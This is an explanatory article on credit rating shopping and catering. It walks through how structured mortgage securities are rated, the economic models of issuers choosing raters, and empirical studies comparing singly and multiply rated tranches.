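# Rating shopping and the alternatives to letting issuers choose their credit raters

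## How credit ratings are ordered, paid for and used

A credit rating is a letter grade that expresses a rating agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default on a debt, or of how much lenders should expect to lose. According to the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, rating agencies arose because investors know less about a borrower than the borrower does. The NAIC also says that a rating covers only credit risk, not the risk that market prices will move.

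The issuer (the company, bank or public body that sells the debt) usually chooses the rating agency and pays its fee. An issuer can therefore collect opinions from several agencies and publish only the favourable ones, a practice called rating shopping. Reformers have mainly proposed having a third party assign the agency or having investors pay it. A similar problem arises in AI, where developers mostly choose the outside bodies that test their models.

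### One mortgage security, from loan pool to sale

Rating shopping matters most in structured finance, the business of pooling loans or other assets and selling securities whose payments come from the pool. Suppose an investment bank, called the arranger, buys several thousand home loans from the lender that made them and transfers them to a trust. Lawyers must conclude that the transfer is a true sale, so that the arranger's creditors have no claim on the loans if it fails. The arranger also has reason to pay for a check on the loans, because the lender knows more about the borrowers than the arranger does.

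Next the arranger proposes a structure that divides the claims on the pool into tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order. In a hypothetical pool of $500 million, the junior tranche might be $30 million, the middle tranche $70 million and the senior tranche $400 million. If defaults cost the pool $50 million, the junior holders lose all $30 million, the middle holders lose $20 million and the senior holders lose nothing. In general, when the pool loses L, a tranche that absorbs losses between a and d loses min(max(L − a, 0), d − a). The two lower tranches here give the senior tranche a cushion of $100 million, or 20% of the pool. Much of the agency's work is judging whether that cushion is large enough for the rating the arranger wants.

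Grades run down from AAA in steps called notches: AA+, AA, AA-, A+ and so on. The lowest investment grade is BBB- at S&P and Fitch, and Baa3 at Moody's. Anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk".

Before hiring a rating agency, the arranger can send the loan data and the proposed structure to several agencies. Each gives an indicative rating, which is a private, preliminary grade. Jerome Fons, managing director of credit policy at Moody's until August 2007, testified that issuers of structured debt would invite agencies to preview the pools and offer preliminary views, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*.

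The arranger can then enlarge the cushion against losses, replace weak loans or take the business to another agency. A company that wants a rating on an ordinary bond has much less room to adjust, since it cannot restructure itself to suit an agency's model in the weeks before a sale. A statement at a U.S. Senate hearing on the mortgage crisis pointed to the agencies' close contact with issuers while deals were taking shape. It quoted Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who had accused the agencies of "playing both coach and referee in the debt game".

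Once the arranger has hired an agency, a committee of its analysts decides the grade. US rules bar sales staff from taking part, but this is hard to enforce. In examinations that ended in September 2024, SEC staff found that a senior employee with a sales role at one small agency had spoken to an analyst about the need for certain rating actions. The agency then called an unscheduled committee meeting at short notice. It denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings, but its independent directors issued a warning letter.

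After the vote, the agency publishes the ratings and the arranger sells the tranches. The arranger both requests the rating and pays for it. *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*, from the law blog SEC Actions, describes how SEC staff examined this conflict of interest at Fitch, Moody's and S&P in 2008. Analysts keep reviewing the rating while the security is outstanding.

The documents for one Citigroup mortgage security, CMLTI 2006-NC2, match these steps. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, gathered them. They include a report on the loans by Clayton, an outside reviewer, then S&P's rating summary, its pre-closing checklist, a true sale letter and tax opinion, the ratings letter to Citigroup and S&P's invoice.

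Many deals carry several ratings. In 2023 arrangers sold 26 US "conduit" securities, which pool loans on many commercial properties. According to SEC staff figures, Fitch and Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) each rated all 26, while Moody's and S&P rated 13 apiece, an average of three agencies per deal. These figures count an agency as having rated a deal even if it graded only one tranche, so some tranches may have fewer ratings than the deal as a whole.

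### Why a grade matters in law

Investors use credit ratings as information. Regulators have also written ratings into rules, so a high rating has value even if nobody believes it.

In 1936 US regulators barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade. In 1975 the SEC introduced a capital rule for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their clients. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), a debt security's rating helped determine its capital charge under this rule, which is the amount of its own money a firm must keep against possible losses. Raising the charge on a $100 million holding from 2% to 10% would raise that amount from $2 million to $10 million. From 1991, money market funds could hold only securities that at least two recognised agencies had placed in one of their two highest categories.

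These rules make some notches matter far more than others. A fall from BBB- to BB+ can exclude a whole class of buyers, while a fall from A to A- may cost the issuer a little extra interest.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings. But insurance is regulated mostly by the states, which still rely on them. Under a "filing exemption", a bond held by an insurer receives its regulatory designation automatically from a rating, without review by the valuation office of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), roughly 80% of US insurers' fixed-income securities receive their designations this way.

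A rule that relies on ratings has to specify whose ratings count. The SEC created the category of nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) for this purpose in 1975, and its staff accepted S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The SEC published no criteria for entry. The Mercatus Center counts only four more agencies designated over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the field to the original three by the end of 2000.

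Congress replaced that informal system with registration in a 2006 law. An agency now applies to the SEC with certifications from large institutional investors. The SEC must register the agency unless it finds, for example, that the agency lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity. Registration is little evidence of quality, because the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC staff state that registration is no "seal of approval". The SEC's *Current NRSROs* lists ten agencies, eight of which registered between September 2007 and February 2008. The same ten filed annual certifications in March 2026, according to SECFilingData's *Form NRSRO-CE Filings*.

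### How issuers came to pay

For the first sixty years, investors paid for credit ratings. John Moody established that model in 1909, and agencies sold their ratings to subscribers in printed books. The large agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s.

The usual explanation is free-riding. Investors who had not bought the books could get the ratings from those who had, and cheap photocopying made this easier, according to Financial History (2015). Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $5,000 to each of 50 investors, or $250,000 in total. If ten investors subscribe at $5,000 each and the other forty copy the rating, the agency collects $50,000 and loses money, even though the rating is worth more to investors than it costs to produce.

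Another explanation is weak demand. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a Senate investigation, quotes an academic expert who said that investors lost interest in buying ratings after the agencies failed to foresee the fall in bond values that began in late 1929. By this account, the business had been stagnant for decades before issuers began to pay, so copying could only have been part of the problem.

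Regulation gave issuers a reason to pay for ratings, because a bond without an acceptable grade had fewer possible buyers. But the 1975 capital rule came after the agencies had begun charging issuers, so it may have entrenched that model but cannot have started it. The 1936 bank rule came early enough, but the agencies didn't switch until more than three decades later. Free-riding better explains when they switched, while regulation better explains why issuers kept paying.

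Fons assigned "a large part of the blame" for the crisis of 2008 to issuer payment and rating shopping. Some economists put more weight on the rules that forced investors to rely on ratings, noting that agencies had had the same conflict of interest since the early 1970s without a comparable disaster. The two views are compatible. Issuer payment tempts agencies to give generous ratings, legal reliance on ratings makes a good one more valuable, and structured finance gave arrangers a product that they could adjust until it earned one.

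### How concentrated the business is

In 1975 S&P, Moody's and Fitch were the only NRSROs. They accounted for 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007, when agencies began reporting their numbers to the SEC. By the end of 2023 their share was 94.15%, according to the SEC staff report of January 2025, with S&P at 50.0%, Moody's at 31.7% and Fitch at 12.5%. Their share of the industry's revenue fell from 94.1% in 2020 to 91.9% in 2023. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* also lists a newer staff report, dated April 2026.

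The figures that make up the total differ widely between kinds of debt. Government securities account for more than three quarters of all outstanding ratings, and few smaller agencies compete to rate them.

| Rating category, end of 2023 | Share of all outstanding ratings | Share of S&P, Moody's and Fitch within the category |
|---|---:|---:|
| Government securities | 76.8% | 98.9% |
| Asset-backed securities | 8.8% | 67.2% |
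| Financial institutions | 7.4% | 88.7% |
| Corporate issuers | 5.9% | 86.4% |
| Insurance companies | 1.0% | 58.6% |

Arrangers have the most choice in the asset-backed category. DBRS held 22.9% of those ratings and KBRA 9.8%, although DBRS's figure rose in 2023 largely because it reclassified ratings previously filed under government securities. New business gives a more current picture than the stock of old ratings. KBRA led new business in mortgage-backed securities for 2025 (Bancroft, 2026, *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*), but by the second quarter of 2026 Fitch was first in both mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities (Bancroft, 2026, *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q*).

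Elsewhere, investors' own rules help the largest agencies keep their position. According to a critical opinion piece in Open Banker, mutual funds, pension plans and insurers routinely name S&P or Moody's, and sometimes Fitch, in their investment guidelines. An issuer that wants to sell to those investors must hire one of the agencies named, whatever a smaller agency would charge or conclude.

### Four separate questions

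Debates about reform tend to conflate four questions: who picks the rater, who pays, who sees the result, and who gains from a high grade. The answers vary between rating arrangements. In the mortgage deal above, the arranger picks and pays the agencies, and the market sees the grades from those it hired. The arranger gains from high grades because it can sell the tranches at lower interest rates.

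A rating agency can choose to rate a product without being hired by the issuer. SEC Rule 17g-5 requires issuers of structured products to share their data with agencies they did not hire, so that those agencies can publish unsolicited ratings. Few do, because nobody pays them for the work. GlobalCapital's opinion piece *Dealers should pay for credit ratings* calls the rule "a damp squib".

Investors can pay for ratings by subscription, as they did with John Moody and later with Egan-Jones, a small agency that revived the model. A subscription agency may also decide which borrowers to cover, but investor payment doesn't require this, since investors could pay for a rating from an agency that the issuer had picked.

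Some ratings are private, meaning the agency gives them only to the issuer or to a specified group of investors. Insurers are prominent users of private ratings, according to SEC staff, and small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of those on insurers' investments.

A bond's buyer, like its seller, can gain from a high grade. An investor ordinarily wants an accurate rating, since an inflated one leads it to overpay. But for an insurer, the grade can also determine how much capital it must hold against the bond. If the insurer is comfortable with the risk, an inflated grade lets it earn the same interest with less of its own money tied up.

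## How an issuer shops for a rating

Rating shopping makes published grades too high on average even when every agency grades honestly, because the issuer chooses which grades investors see. In rating catering, by contrast, the agency raises its grade to win or keep a client.

### How honest errors become inflated grades

Suppose several agencies assess the same bond, and each agency's grade equals the correct grade plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s, measured in notches. An issuer that hired one agency at random and published its grade regardless of the result would get the correct grade on average.

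Suppose the issuer consults two agencies and publishes the higher grade. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Each agency's expected error is zero, so the bias is half the expected gap. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the expected gap is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, and the published grade is on average 0.56s too high. If s is one notch, that is a little over half a notch.

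The bias grows with the number of agencies. It is 0.85s for the best of three, according to the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic*, and 1.16s for the best of five, according to the table *Expected values of normal order statistics*. Compared with the second agency, the third adds about half as much bias, and the fifth adds less than a quarter as much.

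These figures assume independent errors, but agencies look at the same loan data and often use similar models. Each error has a part that all the agencies share and a part specific to each agency. The shared part moves every grade by the same amount, so the issuer gains nothing from it by choosing among agencies. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the agency-specific part has standard deviation s√(1 − r), and the bias is also multiplied by √(1 − r). Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009) prove this in *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*.

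| Agencies consulted | Bias if errors are independent | Bias if r = 0.5 | Bias if r = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.40s | 0.18s |
| 3 | 0.85s | 0.60s | 0.27s |
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.82s | 0.37s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 1.09s | 0.49s |

A high correlation between agencies' ratings limits shopping, but it doesn't make the ratings accurate. If all the agencies underestimate how often mortgages default together, all their ratings will be too high and an issuer will have no need to shop.

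Publishing more than one grade reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. An issuer that consults three agencies and publishes the best two grades shows investors an average that is 0.42s too high. If it publishes the best two of five, the average is 0.83s too high. So an issuer may still have shopped for its ratings even if it publishes two.

An issuer often needs a specific grade, such as the AAA that gives it access to a market or the BBB- that keeps its bond from being classed as junk. Suppose an honest agency has a 20% chance of giving that grade to a deal that doesn't deserve it. If three agencies judge the deal independently, the chance that at least one gives the grade is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five agencies, it is about 67%.

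### Why complex securities invite shopping

Issuers began paying for ratings in the early 1970s, so anyone who blames the 2008 crisis on rating shopping has to explain why the damage took three decades to appear. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) attribute the delay to a change in the securities being sold. They point out that sales of collateralised debt obligations, which repackage other debts into tranches, rose from less than $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Such products are hard to rate, so honest agencies can disagree about them.

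In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, an issuer has a fixed quantity of a risky asset to sell. Two agencies can each produce a rating, which is a signal equal to the asset's true payoff plus an error with mean zero. A more complex asset is defined as one whose ratings have a larger error variance. The issuer buys one private rating, looks at it and decides whether to buy another. It then publishes none, one or both, paying a further fee for each.

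The asset goes to auction. Each investor submits a schedule of the quantities it would buy at various prices, and the issuer sells everything at the single price that clears the market. Investors dislike risk, so with interest rates set to zero the price is

price = expected payoff − k × variance of the payoff,

where both terms depend on the published ratings, and k is larger when investors are more averse to risk or the issuer has more to sell. Publishing a second rating always reduces the variance, which raises the price. But if that rating is the lower of the two, it also reduces the expected payoff. The issuer weighs one effect against the other.

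In this example, investors expect an asset to pay $100, with a variance of 16, and k is 0.5. Without a rating, the asset sells for $92. The table below adds two ratings, first for a simple asset, whose rating errors have a standard deviation of $2, and then for a complex one, whose errors have a standard deviation of $4. Investors take the published ratings at face value, and publishing a rating is free.

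| | Simple asset | Complex asset |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ratings received | $101 and $100 | $106 and $97 |
| Price if the issuer publishes only the higher | $99.20 | $99.00 |
| Price if it publishes both | $99.56 | $98.33 |
| Issuer's choice | Publish both | Hide the lower |

Under these assumptions, the issuer publishes the lower rating if it exceeds the price that the higher one would fetch alone. It usually does when the two ratings are close together, because investors' dislike of risk holds that price down, but often doesn't when they are far apart.

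Complexity also affects whether the issuer seeks a second opinion. Suppose a preliminary rating costs $50,000 in fees and staff time, and each extra notch adds $200,000 to the proceeds of the sale. A second agency raises the expected best grade by 0.56s, which is worth about $113,000 × s. That covers the cost only if the agencies disagree enough for s to exceed 0.44 notches.

Skreta and Veldkamp summarise their result as such a threshold, but their full model is more complicated. For a very simple asset, one rating resolves nearly all the uncertainty and a second isn't worth its fee, so the issuer publishes one and the bias is negligible. For a very complex asset, investors largely ignore ratings, so issuers eventually stop buying them and the bias disappears. In their numerical example, the number of private ratings goes from one to two as complexity rises, then back to one and finally to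 none. The bias rises with complexity over most of that range before it collapses. The model therefore explains rating inflation in securities that are hard to rate but whose ratings investors still rely on, which fairly describes mortgage securities before 2008.

An issuer may prefer a more complex asset. Investors pay less for an asset they understand less well, but agencies also disagree more about it, which raises the highest rating the issuer can publish. If it had to publish every rating it obtained, complexity would only lower the price, and the issuer would choose the simpler asset.

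More competition among agencies makes the bias worse, or at best leaves it unchanged. An additional agency gives the issuer another chance at a high rating, and if competition also lowers the price of preliminary ratings, issuers will get more of them. The harm depends on the issuer choosing the agency, because a larger number of agencies would create no extra bias if somebody else picked one and the issuer had to publish its rating.

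### Investors who expect shopping

The argument so far rests on the weak premise that investors take the ratings they see at face value. An investor who knows that the issuer consulted three agencies, and that their errors have a standard deviation of one notch, can subtract 0.85 notches from the best grade and, on average, pay the right price.

If investors know how many agencies each issuer consulted, issuers may even end up publishing every rating. Investors who know that an issuer is withholding a second rating will assume it is bad, so an issuer whose hidden rating is only slightly disappointing does better to publish it. Once such issuers have published, investors assume that the ratings still hidden are even worse, and the issuers with the next-best ratings publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst ratings could be hidden, and hiding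 those achieves nothing because investors already assume the worst.

Skreta and Veldkamp assume in their model that investors treat every published rating as unbiased and infer nothing from a missing one. They argue that most past ratings were of simple assets, for which shopping hardly mattered, so even a rational investor would need a long run of results from complex assets to notice the change. They accept that fully informed investors would cause unraveling. In a shorter article, *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (2009), they add that if investors had learned from the crisis to discount ratings, the problem had "corrected itself", though a new kind of security could revive it.

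The defence is plausible for 2006, but it is a weak explanation of a permanent problem. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) finds that buyers of corporate bonds do demand higher yields when shopping has probably inflated the rating.

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, show that bias can persist even when investors make no systematic mistakes. In their model, the outcome depends on whether investors can see which agencies the issuer has approached. If they can, unraveling occurs and the issuer publishes every rating it has bought. Otherwise, investors can't tell whether a missing rating was withheld or never requested.

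The model concerns a project that needs funding. In one numerical example, the project costs 1 and pays 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Four projects in ten are good, so the average project is worth 0.8 and nobody should fund it without more information. Each rating is either high or low and is correct nine times in ten. After one high rating, the project has an 86% chance of being good and is worth 1.71. After two high ratings, it is worth 1.96. After one high and one low, the ratings cancel out and the project is worth 0.8 again.

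Suppose an issuer has one high rating and investors believe that nobody shops. The issuer can buy a second rating in private. If it is also high, which has a 79% chance, the issuer publishes both and the price rises by 0.25. If it is low, the issuer hides it and still gets 1.71. The second rating is therefore worth about 0.20 to the issuer. It is worth only 0.04 to society, because its only benefit is that a low rating, which has a 21% chance, could prevent the funding of a project that costs 1 and is worth 0.8. When the fee is below 0.20, the issuer shops, so investors cannot go on believing that nobody does.

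The opposite belief, that everybody shops, cannot last either. A single high rating would then reveal that the issuer was hiding a low one. Sangiorgi and Spatt find an equilibrium between the two, in which some issuers seek a second rating and others stop at one. For one set of costs, 68% of the issuers with a high first rating go on to a second. Of 1,000 such issuers:

- 320 stop and publish one high rating;
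- 534 obtain a second high rating and publish both;
- 146 obtain a low rating, hide it and publish one high rating.

Investors see 466 projects with a single high rating and can't tell for which 146 the issuer is hiding a low one. But they know the proportion, so they pay 1.43 instead of 1.71. About 29% of these projects fail, compared with 14% if nobody had shopped.

Investors break even, but the 146 issuers with a hidden low rating raise money for projects that are worth less than they cost. The 320 honest issuers sell at a discount because they cannot prove that they bought only one rating. Issuers also pay for many second ratings whose cost exceeds their social value. The agencies collect those fees, and in the model they have a reason to keep their dealings with issuers confidential.

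When contacts are hidden, the model has several equilibria, so it doesn't predict a single amount of shopping. But if ratings are cheap enough, all of these equilibria are inefficient. For a designer, the number of agencies consulted may matter more than the content of the unpublished opinions, because investors can infer a good deal about an opinion once they know it exists.

That number has been hard to learn. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of rating shopping and that the market did not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals". The SEC proposed in 2009 to make issuers' preliminary ratings public but never adopted the rule. Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that such a rule could work well. Informal advice is hard to distinguish from a rating, and an arranger that changes a deal slightly can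 say that the earlier opinion concerned a different security.

Sceptical investors also can't undo the effect of an inflated rating on capital requirements. An insurer may know that a bond rated A deserves a BBB and price it accordingly, but its regulator's capital rule will still treat the bond as an A.

### Agencies that bend their own grades

Agencies report honestly in both of these models, but they can lie in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010). In that model, an agency studies an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad and receives a private signal of its quality. It then offers the issuer a report, and the issuer pays the fee only if it publishes the report. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take the rating at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a pension fund manager might be trusting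 because the manager's pay depends little on how the investments turn out.

When the signal is bad, an honest report earns the agency nothing, because the issuer won't buy it. A false good report earns the fee. But if the investment later defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it all its future profits. The agency therefore caters when

fee > e × p × R,

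where e is the probability that its signal is correct, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults and R is the value of its future profits.

Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 25% of the time and future profits are worth $4 million. The expected cost of lying is 0.8 × 0.25 × $4 million, or $800,000, so a fee of $500,000 wouldn't tempt the agency. In a boom, when only 10% of bad investments default, the expected cost falls to $320,000, so the same fee would tempt it. A boom may also bring in more trusting investors. They will overpay for a highly rated security, which lets the issuer pay the agency more for the rating.

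The model probably overstates how effective reputation is. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, and they call this assumption "somewhat extreme". Real agencies can usually blame bad luck or a faulty rating model, particularly when their competitors gave the same grade.

Competition between agencies has mixed effects. With two agencies, each can charge only for what its good report adds to the other's, so a lie brings in less money. But each agency also has less future profit to lose, and the issuer has more chances to shop. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies serve the market less well than one honest agency, because an issuer with one good report and one bad one will hide the bad one from trusting investors. Two honest agencies are still better than a monopolist that inflates its grades,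 so catering does more harm than shopping in this model.

If issuers shop among honest agencies, the full set of ratings, published and unpublished, is correct on average, and only the published ones are biased. If agencies cater to issuers, the full set is biased too. Forcing issuers to publish every rating would therefore remove the bias caused by shopping but not the bias caused by catering.

In practice the two reinforce each other, since an agency has more reason to loosen a grade when the issuer can easily go elsewhere. Moody's share of ratings on commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards, according to a 2007 news report that Sangiorgi and Spatt cite. Complexity adds to the problem, because when the method leaves room for judgement, an agency can defend several grades and an issuer can press for the highest.

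An issuer can also return to the same agency after a bad report. Bolton and colleagues extend their model to let the issuer split the investment into a senior and a junior tranche, keep the junior one and submit the senior one for a new rating. The issuer makes the senior tranche just safe enough to earn a good grade. In the model, this only helps the issuer sell more to trusting investors, and total welfare falls. This result understates the value of tranching in general, because investors in the model do not differ in how much risk they want. But the model does explain why an arranger would aim for the minimum that a grade requires.

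### Fees that depend on the grade

Before 2008, an agency that rated structured products usually received its fee only if the issuer used the rating. An earlier draft by Veldkamp and Skreta quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, as saying that banks paid only if the agency delivered the desired rating. These contingent fees encourage both shopping and catering.

Charging most of the fee only on publication encourages shopping because the issuer pays little for a rating it doesn't use. In the earlier example, a preliminary rating cost the issuer $50,000, and a second one was worth seeking only if the agencies' errors had a standard deviation above 0.44 notches. If $45,000 of that is due only on publication, trying another agency costs $5,000 and the threshold falls to 0.04 notches. The issuer would then shop for ratings on almost any security about which agencies could disagree.

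Unraveling depends on investors treating an unpublished rating as bad news. A contingent fee also makes that inference less reliable, because an issuer may withhold a good second rating to avoid the fee for publishing it. An issuer with a bad rating can then claim the same reason.

Paying agencies upfront would end catering in the model of Bolton and colleagues. In that model, an agency with a bad signal collects its fee only if it reports a good rating. If it received the same fee for either report, it would gain nothing by lying and would still risk its reputation. The issuer could still shop, however, by hiding the reports it disliked.

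Outside the model, an agency paid upfront is still tempted to please the issuer, because the issuer chooses who rates its next deal. In an SEC sample that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the subprime mortgage deals, and 11 accounted for 92% of the collateralised debt obligations built from subprime debt. An agency that disappointed one of these arrangers risked losing the fees from many later deals, even if it had already been paid for the current one.

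## How to tell whether ratings were shopped for

Outsiders can rarely prove that an issuer shopped for a rating, because the rejected opinions stay private, but insiders occasionally describe a case. Eric Kolchinsky, who headed the Moody's team for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) built from asset-backed securities, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker then brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted, according to testimony quoted in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013). Investors would have seen both ratings but not Moody's refusal.

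Emails, fee records and preliminary ratings can prove shopping in a single deal, but usually only an investigator with legal powers can get them. Everyone else has to infer it from the published ratings and how the securities later performed.

### Comparing one rating with several

The most common test compares securities that have one rating with similar securities that have several. Suppose 1,000 issuers each want a AAA for a deal, and half of the deals deserve it. An honest agency gives a AAA to 90% of the deals that deserve it and 20% of those that don't. Each issuer asks two such agencies, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only the AAAs.

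Of these deals, 425 end up with two AAAs, and only 20 of those (5%) are undeserving. Another 250 have one AAA, and 160 of those (64%) are undeserving. Pure shopping therefore predicts that securities with only one rating will do worse, because another agency refused to give many of them a AAA.

Now suppose the agencies cater, so that whenever one honestly arrives at a AAA, the other matches it to keep the business. All 675 deals now have two AAAs, and 180 of them (27%) are undeserving. If another 1,000 issuers with the same mix of deals had each asked just one honest agency, only 18% of the AAAs would be undeserving, so a deal with two AAAs is more likely to be undeserving than a deal with one.

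The test is weakened by the fact that issuers choose how many ratings to buy. If investors insist on more ratings for riskier or more complicated securities, those securities may do worse for reasons unrelated to the agencies. A fair comparison requires securities of the same type and year.

### Mortgage securities where one rating was a bad sign

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) ran this test by comparing the original ratings of 30,499 structured finance tranches with their ratings in January 2008. The tranches were the assets inside 534 CDOs sold between 2005 and 2007 and insured by MBIA or Ambac.

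About 6% of the tranches had one rating, 59% had two and 27% had three. The rest had none. At first sight the results contradict the shopping explanation:

| Ratings at issue | Share later downgraded |
|---|---:|
| One | 12.8% |
| Two | 16.2% |
| Three | 21.8% |

But the groups held different loans. Among home equity securities, which included subprime mortgages, 44% had three ratings, compared with 11% of other residential mortgage securities. Singly rated tranches were also more common in 2004 than in 2006, and loans from 2006 performed very badly. The raw comparison is therefore partly between safer, older loans and riskier, newer ones.

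Once Benmelech and Dlugosz controlled for the security's type and year, the pattern reversed. A downgrade was 6.1 percentage points more likely for a tranche with one rating than for one with three, and 7.5 points more likely than for one with two. The estimates are imprecise. The 6.1-point gap has a standard error of 3.0, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 12 points. Among downgraded tranches, those with one rating fell 1.8 notches further than those with two.

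Tranches rated only by S&P, which made up 70% of the singly rated group, did worst. S&P's model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which often let arrangers reach their target rating with a smaller cushion against losses. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put 35 tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and it was the only rater in 14 of those deals. Mark Adelson, a researcher at the investment bank Nomura, thought this probably reflected shopping. If so, S&P's lenient model was enough to attract issuers, without S&P having to adjust ratings to please them.

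The main objection is that shopping may not explain much of the crisis. Most of the tranches had two or three ratings, and Benmelech and Dlugosz themselves doubt that shopping caused the collapse. They add that an issuer could threaten to drop one of its two agencies, which might make both more lenient. The single-versus-multiple test would not detect this, because the security would still have two ratings.

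### CDOs where two ratings were a bad sign

Griffin and colleagues studied the AAA tranches of CDOs rather than the securities inside the CDOs. Their sample covers 2,790 CDOs sold between 1997 and 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA debt. Moody's and S&P both rated 85% of that debt. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value received AAA from both.

To avoid relying on the agencies' own later opinions, Griffin and colleagues counted "events of default", which are breaches of conditions in a deal's documents, such as a missed interest payment. After allowing for year, type of collateral and initial yield, the odds of such an event for deals rated by only one of the two agencies were 0.37 times the odds for deals rated by both. For example, if 30% of the deals rated by both had an event of default, about 14% of the deals rated by only one would have had one.

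The evidence from downgrades up to June 2010 is more mixed. For deals that S&P had rated without Moody's, the odds of a downgrade by S&P were about half those for deals with both ratings. Deals that Moody's had rated without S&P showed no clear difference after adjustment for initial yields. The poor record of doubly rated deals also comes mostly from those sold in the last years of the boom. Those sold before 2006 defaulted about as often as singly rated ones, or slightly less often.

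Investors had expected the opposite, accepting a yield about 0.04 percentage points lower when both agencies had rated a deal. On an average AAA tranche of $547 million, the lower yield raised the price by about $1.5 million, while a rating cost around $500,000. Arrangers therefore had good reason to want a second AAA, and an agency that refused to give one risked losing the fee.

This comparison alone cannot establish catering. Only 11% of the deals had a single rating, and nobody knows why their arrangers got only one. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers may have sought two ratings for marginal deals, or aimed deals with two ratings at less sophisticated investors.

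### Why the two studies disagree

Griffin and colleagues attribute the different results partly to Benmelech and Dlugosz's data ending in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. They also point out that a CDO is different from the securities inside it. But the type of CDO doesn't explain the different results, because they found the same pattern when they restricted their sample to CDOs built from asset-backed securities.

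The grade may matter more. All the tranches in the Griffin study were AAA, compared with about one in six of those in Benmelech and Dlugosz's main regressions. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) examined AAA and lower-rated mortgage-backed securities separately. Below AAA, tranches with one rating lost more than those with several, as we would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. At AAA, 93% of securities had two or three AAA ratings, and those ratings agreed 97% of the time.

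An abstract of the same research for the Erasmus Finance Seminars (2013) suggests a reason. Some investors could buy a tranche only if it had several AAA ratings, so the agencies may have converged on AAA to meet that requirement. On this account, arrangers shopped for ratings on tranches below AAA, where one good rating was enough to sell a tranche, while agencies catered on AAA tranches, where one rating often wasn't enough.

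That is the most plausible reading, though Benmelech and Dlugosz's results for AAA tranches don't fit it well. A single rating raised the chance of a downgrade by 13.8 percentage points in one version of their regression, but by a statistically insignificant 7.7 points in another.

The pattern may have changed after the crisis. *A Re-Examination of Rating Shopping and Catering using Post-Crisis Data on CDOs* (Owlett, 2016) repeated part of the Griffin study on 458 deals from 2009 to 2013. Downgrades were 1.8 times as likely for deals with only an S&P rating as for deals with two ratings, and 3.9 times as likely for deals with only a Moody's rating. Owlett concludes that catering had faded while shopping continued. This is weak evidence because it comes from an undergraduate thesis with a small sample, but it shows that a result from the boom may not hold in other periods.

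### Comparing a rating with the agency's own model

A more direct test for catering is to check whether an agency gave a better grade than its own model supported. Griffin and colleagues could run this test on 716 CDOs because early monitoring reports disclosed the agencies' assumptions.

The two agencies almost always published the same grades, even though their assumptions differed widely. Their estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. When Griffin and colleagues put both sets of assumptions through the same model, the share of a deal that qualified as AAA differed by an average of six percentage points.

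The agencies closed the gap with adjustments. If S&P's model allows 70% of a deal to be AAA and S&P rates 80% AAA, the adjustment is 10 points. Under pure shopping, agencies rate honestly and have no reason to base their adjustments on a rival's model, so the two should be unrelated. But when Moody's model allowed 10 points more AAA than S&P's, S&P's upward adjustment was about 7 points larger. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more than Moody's, Moody's adjustment was about 3.5 points larger.

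Adjustments can be legitimate, for instance when an analyst knows something about the CDO's manager that the model leaves out. But useful adjustments should not make a rating less reliable. Here, an S&P adjustment one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a later downgrade by 93% in the simplest comparison. For Moody's, the increase was between 32% and 42%.

S&P also tended to downgrade securities further than Moody's did when it had originally taken a harsher view of the collateral. The agencies seem to have returned to their initial opinions once the securities were sold and they no longer had to compete for the business.

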